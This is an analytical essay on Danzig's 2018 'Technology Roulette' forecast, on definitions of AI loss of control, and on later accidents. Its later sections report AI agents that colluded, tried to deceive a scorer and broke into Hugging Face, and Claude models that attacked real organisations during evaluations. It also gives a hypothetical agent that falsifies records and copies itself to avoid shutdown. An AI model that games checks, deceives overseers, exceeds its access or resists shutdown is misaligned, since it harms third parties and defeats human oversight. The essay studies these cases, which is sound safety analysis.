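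Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving two different standards. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which would allow it to be autonomous for smaller ones.

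The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI "under human control". Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that by 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

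American and Chinese presidents have now agreed twice on human control, the safeguard that Danzig trusted least. The Patriot battery that killed a Navy pilot in 2003 would have met Bessent's standard, because an officer was involved when it fired.

A treaty looks unlikely for now. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report from the same day in which Trump said he and Xi both wanted regulations. Earlier that week, his administration had further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips. The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

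### Would opponents keep their side of the bargain?

The main objection to Danzig's third task is that rivals will not share safety information or keep promises that nobody can check. They have good reason to be secretive, since a country that explains how its targeting system fails could help an enemy cause those failures.

One discouraging example is the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then violated it on a large scale. After a deadly anthrax leak in 1979, the government spent more than a decade blaming contaminated meat, because admitting to the accident would have exposed the weapons programme.

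Danzig replies with the example of nuclear arms control. He told Breaking Defense that it took laborious negotiation and extensive verification, and had imperfect results, but on balance made the world safer. Arms control gave opponents hotlines, inspections and other ways to share information. He thinks they can do the same with new technologies if they start by working out together "the risks of a mistake".

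This reply is more convincing for some measures than for others. If the accidents a precaution prevents would hurt a country more than the precaution's drawbacks, the country will want it for its own sake, and nobody needs to inspect it. The Soviet Union, for example, had reason to want locks on its warheads whatever the Americans did. Verification becomes important when the drawbacks are greater, perhaps because the precaution slows a weapon down. A promise to keep a human in the loop has this problem for any country that thinks its machines would win by reacting faster. Opponents can therefore exchange safety devices and warnings with fairly little trust, but limits on autonomy are much harder to agree on.

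Nuclear inspectors also had something physical to measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside but carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors used a detector to tell them apart by the neutrons they gave off. Nothing similar exists for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Even a perfect inspection might soon be out of date. Patriot's automatic and semi-automatic modes, for example, are settings on the same equipment, so a crew could change them after the inspectors left.

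The military usefulness of autonomous weapons is another obstacle. Trager argues that powerful countries accepted bans on biological and chemical weapons partly because some of them thought they already had more effective weapons. These countries expect autonomous weapons to be very useful, and he thinks some will refuse invasive monitoring, as the Soviet Union did in the 1940s when the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology. In December 2021, after eight years of talks on autonomous weapons at the United Nations, governments barely managed to agree on ten more days of discussion.

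Trager nevertheless thinks an agreement can help even when a country breaks it. Because of the ban on biological weapons, scientists cannot admit to working on them, and hardly any government claims to have them. He believes the ban has probably reduced the weapons' influence on world affairs, even though the Soviet Union violated it. For autonomous weapons, he favours an arrangement like the one for nuclear weapons, in which a few countries may develop the technology and the others receive security guarantees if they do without it. That would address Danzig's concern about the number of owners, at least for weapons that are hard to copy.

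The nuclear precedent has weakened since 2018. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for arms control on AI and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons. The incident channel is one of these. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Triolo believes the channel could remain useful even when tensions rise, but that its survival will depend on how the two governments protect the sensitive information they send through it.

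## Danzig's loss of control and the AI-safety meaning compared

An incident channel works only if both governments agree on what counts as an incident. Loss of control is an obvious candidate, and some laws already use the term. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, includes it among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most capable AI models must report. But AI-safety researchers usually mean something narrower by "loss of control" than Danzig did.

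### How AI-safety researchers define it

The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large international group of experts, gives one of the most widely negotiated definitions of loss of control. Its 2025 edition describes scenarios in which general-purpose AI operates "outside of anyone's control" and people have no obvious way to regain it. The 2026 edition also covers cases in which people could regain control only at extreme cost.

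The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control more broadly than the International AI Safety Report does, as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compare the two definitions in *The Loss of Control Playbook* and mention a coding assistant that wiped a company's production database despite instructions to change nothing. That incident could meet the European definition, since the users had failed to direct the assistant reliably, but it would not meet the report's, because they could easily stop it.

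Stix and colleagues therefore propose three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction.

They reached these degrees by reading 130 works and finding 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic damage, which ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. The line between deviation and bounded loss is about $1.4 billion, based on a US government threshold for a national-level event. All 12 were above it, and four ended in extinction, so this literature is mostly about disasters far larger than a misdirected missile.

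Stix and colleagues use the same dollar figure to measure how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop, so their graph cannot distinguish a severe event that ends quickly from a milder one that nobody can stop. They acknowledge that economic damage may not be a perfect measure.

In defence documents, "loss of control" can refer to an enemy taking over a weapon, the theft of information, a mishap in air combat or interference with command. Danzig's broad meaning was therefore normal for his readers.

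Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start by asking what control is. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable, but would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. This requires four things:

- People must be able to set goals and change them. The Kaiser lacked this ability in 1914.
- They need a working control loop, which senses what is happening, decides what to do and acts.
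- They need enough "variety", meaning enough different responses, strength and time to deal with whatever gets in the way. A Patriot crew with ten seconds has very little.
- The parts of the system must pursue goals that are compatible with each other and with the overall goal.

On this account, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. Courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, for instance, would lose some of their ability to reach sound verdicts. Control also depends on who is meant to have it and at what level, so a crew can lose control of one missile while its government still controls the war. This account covers nearly everything Danzig worried about, but it is too broad to be a good trigger for an emergency warning.

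The table compares Danzig's meaning with the usual AI-safety one.

| Question | Danzig | AI-safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses control? | A national security establishment | Everyone, in the strictest definitions |
| Of what? | Any technology it created, and the effects | An AI system |
| From what cause? | Accidents, emergent effects or sabotage | Mainly misalignment, a mismatch between the system's goals and its makers' |
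| At what scale? | From one missile to a pandemic | Mostly national disasters and worse |
| Can people regain it? | Often, if they have planned for failure | Only at extreme cost, or never |

Danzig's meaning of loss of control includes thefts that the AI-safety meaning excludes. When thieves took EternalBlue from the NSA, the agency lost control in Danzig's sense, but the thieves gained it. Similarly, a stolen AI model that obeyed the thief would not be "outside of anyone's control", as the AI-safety meaning requires.

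### Three invented cases

Suppose an air-defence system mistakes a rescue helicopter for an attack drone. The crew approve the shot, 12 people die, and the crew switch the system off within a minute. Danzig would call this an accident, and also a loss of control because nobody can recall the missile. It doesn't meet the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, since the software has a single purpose and the crew regained control at once. Chin and colleagues would call it a failure of sensing.

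Stix and colleagues would probably call it a deviation. If each life counts as $10 million, the deaths come to $120 million, well below their threshold for bounded loss of control. But if the target had been an airliner with 290 people on board, the deaths would come to $2.9 billion and the event would count as bounded loss of control, even if the crew had switched the system off just as quickly.

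Suppose two navies patrol a strait with automated boats. To keep a small advantage, each navy's software sends out 1.2 boats for every one it detects on the other side. If the first navy starts with 10 boats, the second sends 12, and the first then raises its fleet to about 14. At one response a minute, the navy that responded last has more than 380 boats after 20 minutes.

Both navies' rules determine whether the number of boats grows. If the second navy sent only 0.8 boats for each one it saw, one response from each navy would multiply the number by 1.2 × 0.8, or 0.96, and the confrontation would slowly shrink. The first navy's engineers therefore cannot tell whether their rule is safe unless they know the other navy's, which is probably secret.

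This is an emergent effect, and Danzig's meaning of loss of control fits it best. Each admiral controls their own fleet and can switch off its boats, but whoever does so first leaves hundreds of enemy boats unopposed, so nobody controls the confrontation. Chin and colleagues leave competitive situations like this to further research. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* also leaves out systems with several AI agents or no single controller.

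In the last case, an AI agent manages spare parts for an air force. Its developers reward it for raising the share of aircraft listed as ready to fly, and it finds that changing the records is easier than getting aircraft repaired. When an officer tries to shut it down, it copies itself to a contractor's computers, because it could not raise that share while switched off.

AI-safety researchers have this kind of case in mind when they talk about losing control. The loss is bounded if engineers find every copy after weeks of expensive work, but it meets even the 2025 definition if they have no realistic way to find them. The case is also a loss of control for Danzig, since the air force cannot contain what it created. It fits awkwardly into his three kinds, though, because it begins as an accident, with a badly chosen goal, and continues like sabotage, although no outsider has corrupted anything.

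The difference affects which precautions work. Two independent checks that each miss one accidental fault in ten will together miss one in a hundred. But an agent that learned what both checks overlook could get past them every time. Stuxnet's expiry date worked partly because the worm could not remove it.

Other precautions work against both accidents and misalignment. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the access and permissions its task requires. An agent with no connection to the contractor's network could not easily copy itself there, and an ordinary error could not spread there. Stix and colleagues add that even if researchers solved misalignment, systems would still malfunction occasionally, and a malfunction in a powerful enough system could also lead to catastrophe.

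The two meanings overlap most in what researchers call passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight even though the AI does nothing to undermine it. Danzig's doubts about relying on a human in the loop largely concern this problem. An officer who approves every recommendation without checking it has passively lost control, and will be slow to notice if an AI agent is misleading them.

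### What was already in print in 2018

Four years before Danzig's study, the philosopher Nick Bostrom devoted much of *Superintelligence* (2014) to the "control problem", which is how people could keep a machine far more intelligent than they are from acting against their interests. He argued that almost any goal would give such a machine reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. He also warned that it might cooperate while it was weak and turn on its makers once it was strong.

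*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, brought the subject closer to ordinary engineering. The paper defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. In one example, a cleaning robot earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision. The air-force agent that changes the records fails in the same way.

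*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* appeared in February 2018, three months before Danzig's report, and CNAS was one of the organisations behind it. It covered deliberate attacks by criminals, terrorists and states. It acknowledged two other dangers but left them outside its scope. These were competition that lowers safety standards and conflicts that fast autonomous weapons could cause to spiral out of control, both of which are close to the centre of Danzig's report.

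In January 2017 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, told the Pentagon that general AI was a small part of the field and that fears about it did not match the direction of most research. But in the same report JASON warned that deep learning systems, which learn from data through many layers of calculation, were hard to understand and that engineers had no good way to verify them.

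Danzig's argument did not depend on superintelligence, so it suited readers who had accepted that advice. Breaking Defense introduced his report by contrasting it with Skynet, the fictional AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. An official who thought Skynet was absurd could still believe that a targeting system would make mistakes or that a rival would copy it.

This approach left out agents that resist correction. CNAS's executive summary lists AI systems with pathogens, computer viruses and radiation among the things another country might release by accident. Nothing there suggests that a system might try to avoid recapture.

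Most parts of Danzig's argument already existed. Perrow had explained why complex systems fail, and Paul Scharre had applied that theory to autonomous weapons for CNAS in 2016. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled how a race erodes safety. Danzig's contribution was to combine such ideas with the spread of technology and the limits of deterrence, and to show defence officials that success in their main aim could make accidents more likely. He also applied the argument to organisms and computer viruses, which most writers on AI safety treated separately.

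### Reception among AI-safety researchers

The Center for the Governance of AI, part of the Future of Humanity Institute that Bostrom had founded at Oxford, invited Danzig to a seminar on the report. His discussants were the center's director, Allan Dafoe, and two Oxford specialists in international relations, Janina Dill and Todd Hall. The university's announcement subtitled the talk *The Danger of the Pursuit of Technological Superiority*, which was blunter than the report's own subtitle. The center worked on the political problems of "transformative AI", so it evidently considered his argument about present-day militaries relevant to much more powerful systems.

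Similar ideas appear in Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which divides the dangers into four kinds:

- Malicious use includes terrorists using AI to design pathogens.
- An AI race pushes companies and armed forces to use unsafe systems or hand decisions to machines.
- Organisational risks include accidents, leaks and thefts at AI developers.
- Rogue AIs pursue flawed goals, seek power or deceive the people who supervise them.

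Danzig's report is mostly about the race and organisational accidents, while the air-force agent would be a rogue AI. Hendrycks and colleagues also connect his concerns to misalignment. They fear that competition will lead armed forces to automate warfare until an accident can spiral out of control before anyone intervenes, and lead people more generally to give up control to AI. A rogue AI would be more dangerous in a world where people had already given up that control.

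The similarity doesn't show that Hendrycks and colleagues got these ideas from Danzig, since the older work on accidents and races was available to everyone.

CNAS, Danzig's own think tank, has also paid more attention to the AI-safety meaning of loss of control since 2018. A 2019 CNAS commentary in Foreign Affairs argued that there was "no need to fear a robot uprising" and that the real threat would come from humans. A 2025 CNAS commentary warned that an AI system able to improve itself might become superintelligent and escape human control.

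### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman apply Danzig's title phrase to an uncontrolled superintelligence project. They were responding to calls for the United States to build superintelligence before China. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended developing AI that matches people across most tasks through a programme like the Manhattan Project.

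Supporters of such a race need to assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions and argue that if both were true, a race would be extremely dangerous.

The first danger is war. A decisive advantage would have to overcome an enemy's nuclear deterrent, so a rival that saw the United States nearing success might attack American data centres. The United States could try to hide the project, but Katzke and Futerman think it would be too large. China might hold back if it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time for safety. China could also erase the American lead by stealing the results, but preventing the theft would give it more reason to attack.

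The second danger is losing control of the system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but argue that the assumption of decisive advantage makes it worse and more likely. A system that could defeat every other army could also defeat the one that built it. Such an advantage probably requires a sudden jump in ability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. A sudden jump would leave little time to develop ways to control the system.

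The third danger arises even if control succeeds. The few people in charge of the system would gain power over their own country as well as foreign ones, which could destroy the democracy the project was supposed to defend.

Danzig argued that risk grows as a technology spreads to owners who may be less careful, but Katzke and Futerman think one owner is enough to create the risk. He also accepted that superiority strengthens deterrence, while they think a large enough advantage would destroy the nuclear deterrence that helps keep the peace.

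Katzke and Futerman think countries deciding whether to race face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Many people instead expect countries to race because they see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even if it has promised to stop.

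Suppose a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think even inspections that are far from perfect could prevent a race.

The result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If that value were 9 instead of 2, a government would need to be more than 50 percent confident in its rival's restraint to hold back. If it were 11, no amount of confidence would be enough, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether leaders believe they could win without a war, control the system and keep their own political order. Leaders who are optimistic about all three will want to race, even if they are wrong.

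In another of their examples, Washington thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not. If it fears Chinese dominance as much as extinction, it will build. But if inspections reduced the chance of China building one to less than 10 percent, Washington would have reason not to build.

Katzke and Futerman expect superintelligence to be easier to inspect than most military AI, because training it would require enormous data centres that are visible to satellites. They concede that this could change if developers learned to train models across many sites or with much less computing power. Companies may also build ever more capable models for ordinary customers in the same data centres, so an inspector would have to decide which training run was forbidden.

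Their proposal would do little about the automated boats, because they think a treaty covering all AI is infeasible. They also say a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. The policy Danzig questioned could therefore continue under the treaty they want.

### Danzig on AI after 2018

Danzig's later work takes a different approach from Katzke and Futerman's. *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022) argues that people have lived with artificial intelligences for centuries, in the form of bureaucracies and markets. A bureaucracy reduces a person to entries on a form, a market reduces a product to a price, and a computer reduces both to bits. All three then find patterns in more information than any one mind could handle. Danzig lists the risk of losing control among the problems they share, along with opacity,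 brittleness and a lack of common sense.

In 2018 Danzig treated emergent effects as a danger, but here he adds that they can be the reason for having a system at all. If people could predict what a market would do, they would not need it. How much unpredictability is acceptable to a user depends on the decision.

His advice about control also changed. The 2018 summary emphasised design, but in 2022 he compared learning machines to junior officials, whom an organisation trains and tests, then continues to supervise, audit, promote and sometimes remove. Continued supervision suits a system that changes after testing better than a single approval does. But the comparison fails for an agent that can copy itself, because removing one copy may leave others running. Danzig also warned that societies had centuries to learn how to control bureaucracies and markets but will have much less time with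 machines. *The Third Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, takes up the comparison with officials.

Danzig's 2025 RAND Corporation paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security*, warns officials that they urgently need to prepare for AI's effect on cybersecurity. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he said the Department of Defense already knew about AI but needed to "get out of bed". AI can find software flaws for both attackers and defenders, so whoever uses a new model first gains a large but temporary advantage.

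This call for speed is surprising, because Danzig had warned about the pursuit of superiority. The aim of repairing American software first fits his earlier argument, since repairs make accidents and attacks less harmful. But he also wants the United States to be able to plant attack programs in opponents' systems as a deterrent. Those programs could spread or go off by mistake, the kind of accident he warned about in 2018.

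Danzig described a similar danger to ChinaTalk. If an opponent's AI carried out a cyberattack, American officials might not know whether it was deliberate, a malfunction or something like a laboratory leak. He also explained more fully why he doubts the human in the loop. A president with 30 minutes to respond to a nuclear attack sees only the output of satellites and models that the president probably does not understand, so machines may already have shaped much of the decision.

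Danzig remains sceptical of superintelligence. He calls AI "spiky", meaning that it advances quickly at some tasks and slowly at others, and he doesn't expect one system to displace everything else. *The Manhattan Trap*, by contrast, assumes a sudden jump for the sake of argument. Danzig worries that officials will use the prospect of superintelligence as an excuse to delay.

Danzig also worries about who would own a superintelligence. In 2018 he wrote about governments losing control of what they create, but private companies now build the most capable AI. He compares them to the British East India Company, which eventually had an army twice the size of the British government's. He told ChinaTalk that he cannot imagine leaving a superintelligence in the hands of companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and that the government must work out how to exercise control before a crisis forces it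 to. This concern goes beyond his 2018 definition of losing control, which applies only to technology that a government once controlled.

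## The forecast against events since 2018

Danzig's 2018 forecast concerned the American national security establishment, and he turned to private companies only later. The study's executive summary gave no dates and no number of accidents, so before comparing the forecast with events, one has to decide what should have happened by now if he was right and what would suggest that he was wrong.

### Four expectations

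The executive summary contains four expectations that later events can bear on:

- People will lose control of new technologies repeatedly. The summary published by CNAS expects this "on a number of occasions and in a number of ways". A long period in which armed forces used AI and autonomous systems widely without serious accidents would count against it.
- Interactions between systems will cause some of the losses. If investigators kept tracing accidents to one broken part or one person's mistake, that would count against it.
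- Dangerous capabilities will spread soon after their invention. This would look wrong if the leading country kept them to itself for decades, or if others could make only poor copies.
- Some of the harm will cross borders. This would look wrong if accidents hurt only the countries that caused them. It is the mildest of the four, because the summary says only that other countries' accidents "could" become America's problem.

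Danzig also expects the risk to grow as technology advances. This is his most important claim and the hardest to check, because a list of accidents can show that people lose control but not that they do so more often than before.

### Military accidents

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 a few minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq hours earlier and expected retaliation. Iranian investigators reported that the crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign it, so the airliner seemed to be coming from the wrong direction. The operator could not get an answer from his commanders and fired without permission. An Iranian general said the operator had ten seconds to decide. Canadian investigators complained that Iran's account left much unexplained.

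By that account, the shootdown was an accident, and a person made the final decision with about as much time as the Patriot crews had in 2003. The harm crossed borders, since the dead included citizens of several countries. The shootdown also fits the argument that deterrence can cause accidents, because the crew were on alert for an American strike.

India came close to a much worse accident on 9 March 2022, when it fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake. The missile carried no warhead and landed more than 100 kilometres inside the country, damaging property but killing nobody. India first blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance, but later dismissed three air force officers, saying they had departed from standard procedures. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and Pakistan complained that India had taken two days to admit the mistake.

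Neither case does much to test Danzig's forecast, which was about what happens when armed forces introduce new weapons. The missile system that destroyed Flight 752 was a Soviet design, and cruise missiles are older still. The USS Vincennes had shot down an Iranian airliner in similar circumstances in 1988. Few people doubted in 2018 that armed forces lose control of their weapons, and these accidents show that they still do.

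Documented accidents with military AI are much harder to find, and the best-known report of one was false. In 2023 a US Air Force colonel described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone killed its operator for interfering with its mission. He later said he had misspoken and the scenario was a thought experiment.

Some accidents have involved autonomous boats. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a US Navy drone boat had stalled during a test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another manufacturer's boat hit it and flew over its deck. In another test, a drone boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, but he was rescued unhurt.

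The collision is a small example of what Danzig predicted. An American armed force lost control of a new autonomous system involving boats from two companies. It was mainly an accident, because it began with a software fault, though the damage came from the two boats colliding. But tests are meant to find such faults, and nobody died. If this is among the clearest public cases after eight years, the forecast so far has weak support in military technology.

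The list may be short because armed forces have used AI cautiously, or because they have had accidents and kept them secret. The Navy did not announce the collision, which gives some weight to the second explanation.

### One faulty update and one sabotaged one

The largest computer failure of the period was an accident. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, whose software protects business computers from intruders, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

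The cause was a mismatch between CrowdStrike's program, which supplied 20 values for a certain check, and the update, which required it to read a 21st. The program tried to read memory it should not have accessed, and because it ran deep inside Windows, the whole computer crashed. The mismatch had existed for months without causing trouble because earlier updates had not used the 21st value.

This was an accident, but interaction mattered in two ways. The computers crashed only because the program and the update were combined, and the damage spread so far because airlines, banks and hospitals in many countries relied on the same supplier. The fault arrived through the channel that software makers use to correct faults quickly. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then many machines could not start normally, and people had to repair them by hand.

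Four years earlier, Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-management program made by the American company SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates. The White House later said the attackers had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

This case was sabotage, because an outsider corrupted a system that its operators trusted. It fits the wording of the forecast better than the CrowdStrike failure does, since parts of the American government lost control of their own networks. But the attackers mainly wanted to spy, which governments did long before computers, and the attackers seem to have kept control of what they planted.

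### Biology

Covid-19 could be the most important case, but nobody can count it until its origin is known. If the virus escaped from a laboratory, the pandemic was an accident that killed millions of people. If it passed naturally from animals to people, it isn't evidence of how well anyone controls technology.

American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of the virus that causes COVID-19. In assessments declassified in 2021 and 2023, the National Intelligence Council and four agencies favoured a natural origin with low confidence. The Department of Energy favoured a laboratory accident with low confidence, and the FBI with moderate confidence. The CIA had been undecided, but in January 2025 it said with low confidence that a research-related origin was more likely. Low confidence means that the evidence is thin or doubtful, so counting the agencies on each side cannot settle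 the question. The agencies broadly agree that nobody developed the virus as a weapon.

A smaller leak is better documented. In the summer of 2019, an animal vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used out-of-date disinfectant and released *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a long, feverish illness. More than 10,000 people tested positive. The leak shows that a simple mistake with a living organism can affect thousands of people outside the building, though it was an ordinary industrial accident and did not involve synthetic biology.

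Danzig also expected powerful biological techniques to reach people who were less able or less willing to control them. A randomised trial reported in 2026 tested whether AI speeds this up. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks similar to steps in making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and some could also use AI models from mid-2025.

The trial found no significant difference in how many people completed the core tasks, its main outcome. Four people in the AI group (about 5 percent) and five in the other group (about 7 percent) did so. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Later models may help more. Still, the result is useful evidence against the idea that anyone with a capable AI model can do advanced biology. Novices seem to need hands-on knowledge,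 and Gilli and Gilli thought the same need slowed the copying of jet engines.

### Where capability has spread

Cheap drones have spread quickly among violent groups. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, report that Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Ukrainian counter-intelligence has investigated reports that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn how to fly attack drones, but the attacks had increased well before those reports.

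This fits Danzig's third expectation, but Kempkey and colleagues note that fighters have so far shared human skill rather than knowledge of AI. They call the link between smaller wars and losing control of AI the most speculative part of their study, partly because fighters would first need to get very capable systems.

Open-weight AI models have spread quickly too, while nuclear weapons have not, so capability has spread fastest where people could buy or download it.

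### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most striking case involves two companies, OpenAI and Hugging Face, and no government. Hugging Face stores AI models and datasets for other people to download. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The AI agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

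*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote the paper with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

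OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the exercises the agents discussed. The agents soon found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but they believed that the automatic scorer would also check their methods, so they looked for ways to deceive it.

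Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI says its version did not check how an agent found an answer, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Nobody was physically hurt, and Hugging Face bore most of the harm. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of its credentials. The company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. It had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. The agents also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset, and they later broke into one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

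When Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, it did not know where the attack had come from. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and thought the attacker might be using a commercial model with its protections removed, or an open-weight one. OpenAI discovered its connection to the attack on 20 July and announced it the next day. For several days, the victim of a failed test thought it was dealing with a deliberate attacker. Danzig has warned that governments could likewise mistake each other's accidents for attacks.

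Signs of trouble had appeared earlier. On 12 May one agent left a note asking others for a missing file, and in late May an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team rebuilt the system, which incidentally erased the messages. The managers in charge did not know how significant the messages were and allowed testing to resume. By 8 July the agents were communicating again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several such warnings.

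This part of the story resembles the Patriot failure at Dhahran, where specialists knew about a fault but did not realise how urgent it was. Ding's explanation, that accidents begin in decisions made before anyone uses a system, also fits the impossible exercises.

### Accident, emergent effect or sabotage?

The breach of Hugging Face began as an accident on OpenAI's part. The company set exercises that could not be solved, reduced the usual safeguards for testing and missed the warnings.

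The behaviour emerged when the agents began to work together. Wijk and colleagues think even long-running agents of similar ability could probably not have achieved some of the results alone. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the rest. Testing one agent at a time would have revealed little about this behaviour.

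But interaction was not the only cause. OpenAI found that cheating and forbidden communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Careful testing of individual agents might have found those tendencies.

To Hugging Face, the same events looked like sabotage, because outsiders had deliberately broken into its systems. Whether those outsiders were people makes little difference to the victim. The label therefore depends on whose systems are being considered, which is a weakness in Danzig's three kinds. They work well when the cause and the damage are in the same organisation, but less well when an accident at one organisation becomes an attack on another.

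The evidence could still change. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and did not check the company's own report. OpenAI could remove private information from their report, though they say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where noted. OpenAI's account gives more weight than theirs to the search for answers as a motive. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigations of such incidents to establish whether the behaviour came from particular training runs and whether it appeared suddenly. Without those answers, it is unclear how much of the attack was an emergent effect and how much was a trained habit.

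### Anthropic's incidents and the Medicare portal

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own tests for similar behaviour. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner.

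In the first incident, the organisation shared its name with a fictional company in the exercise. Claude took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the real company's data. In the second, Claude published harmful software in a public library it believed was simulated, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then took and used. In the third, a model looking for its fictional target scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into a real company's application.

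These were all accidents caused by the misunderstanding about internet access. Anthropic calls them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and finds no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. But OpenAI concluded that its own case was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's news report *OpenAI*.

Anthropic's description fits two of its three incidents better than the other. In the first, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company was real and continued anyway. In the second, the model worked out that publishing the software would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Only the model in the third stopped when it realised that its target was real. Better information would have prevented the mistakes, but the models did not always stop the attack when they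 had it.

In a separate case, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The case supports the expectation about borders, because an American company's system reached into another country's government. If nobody told the agent to open those files, the company accidentally caused what was, to the Australian government, an intrusion.

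### What the 2018 framing missed

"Technology Roulette" was most clearly wrong about who would lose control. Danzig expected it to be the national security establishment, but in the AI cases it was private companies testing their own products, so a reader who took the report as advice to the Pentagon would have been watching the wrong organisations. Danzig partly allowed for this. The executive summary published by CNAS ends with the statement that its arguments should have implications for "all discussion about control of dangerous new technologies".

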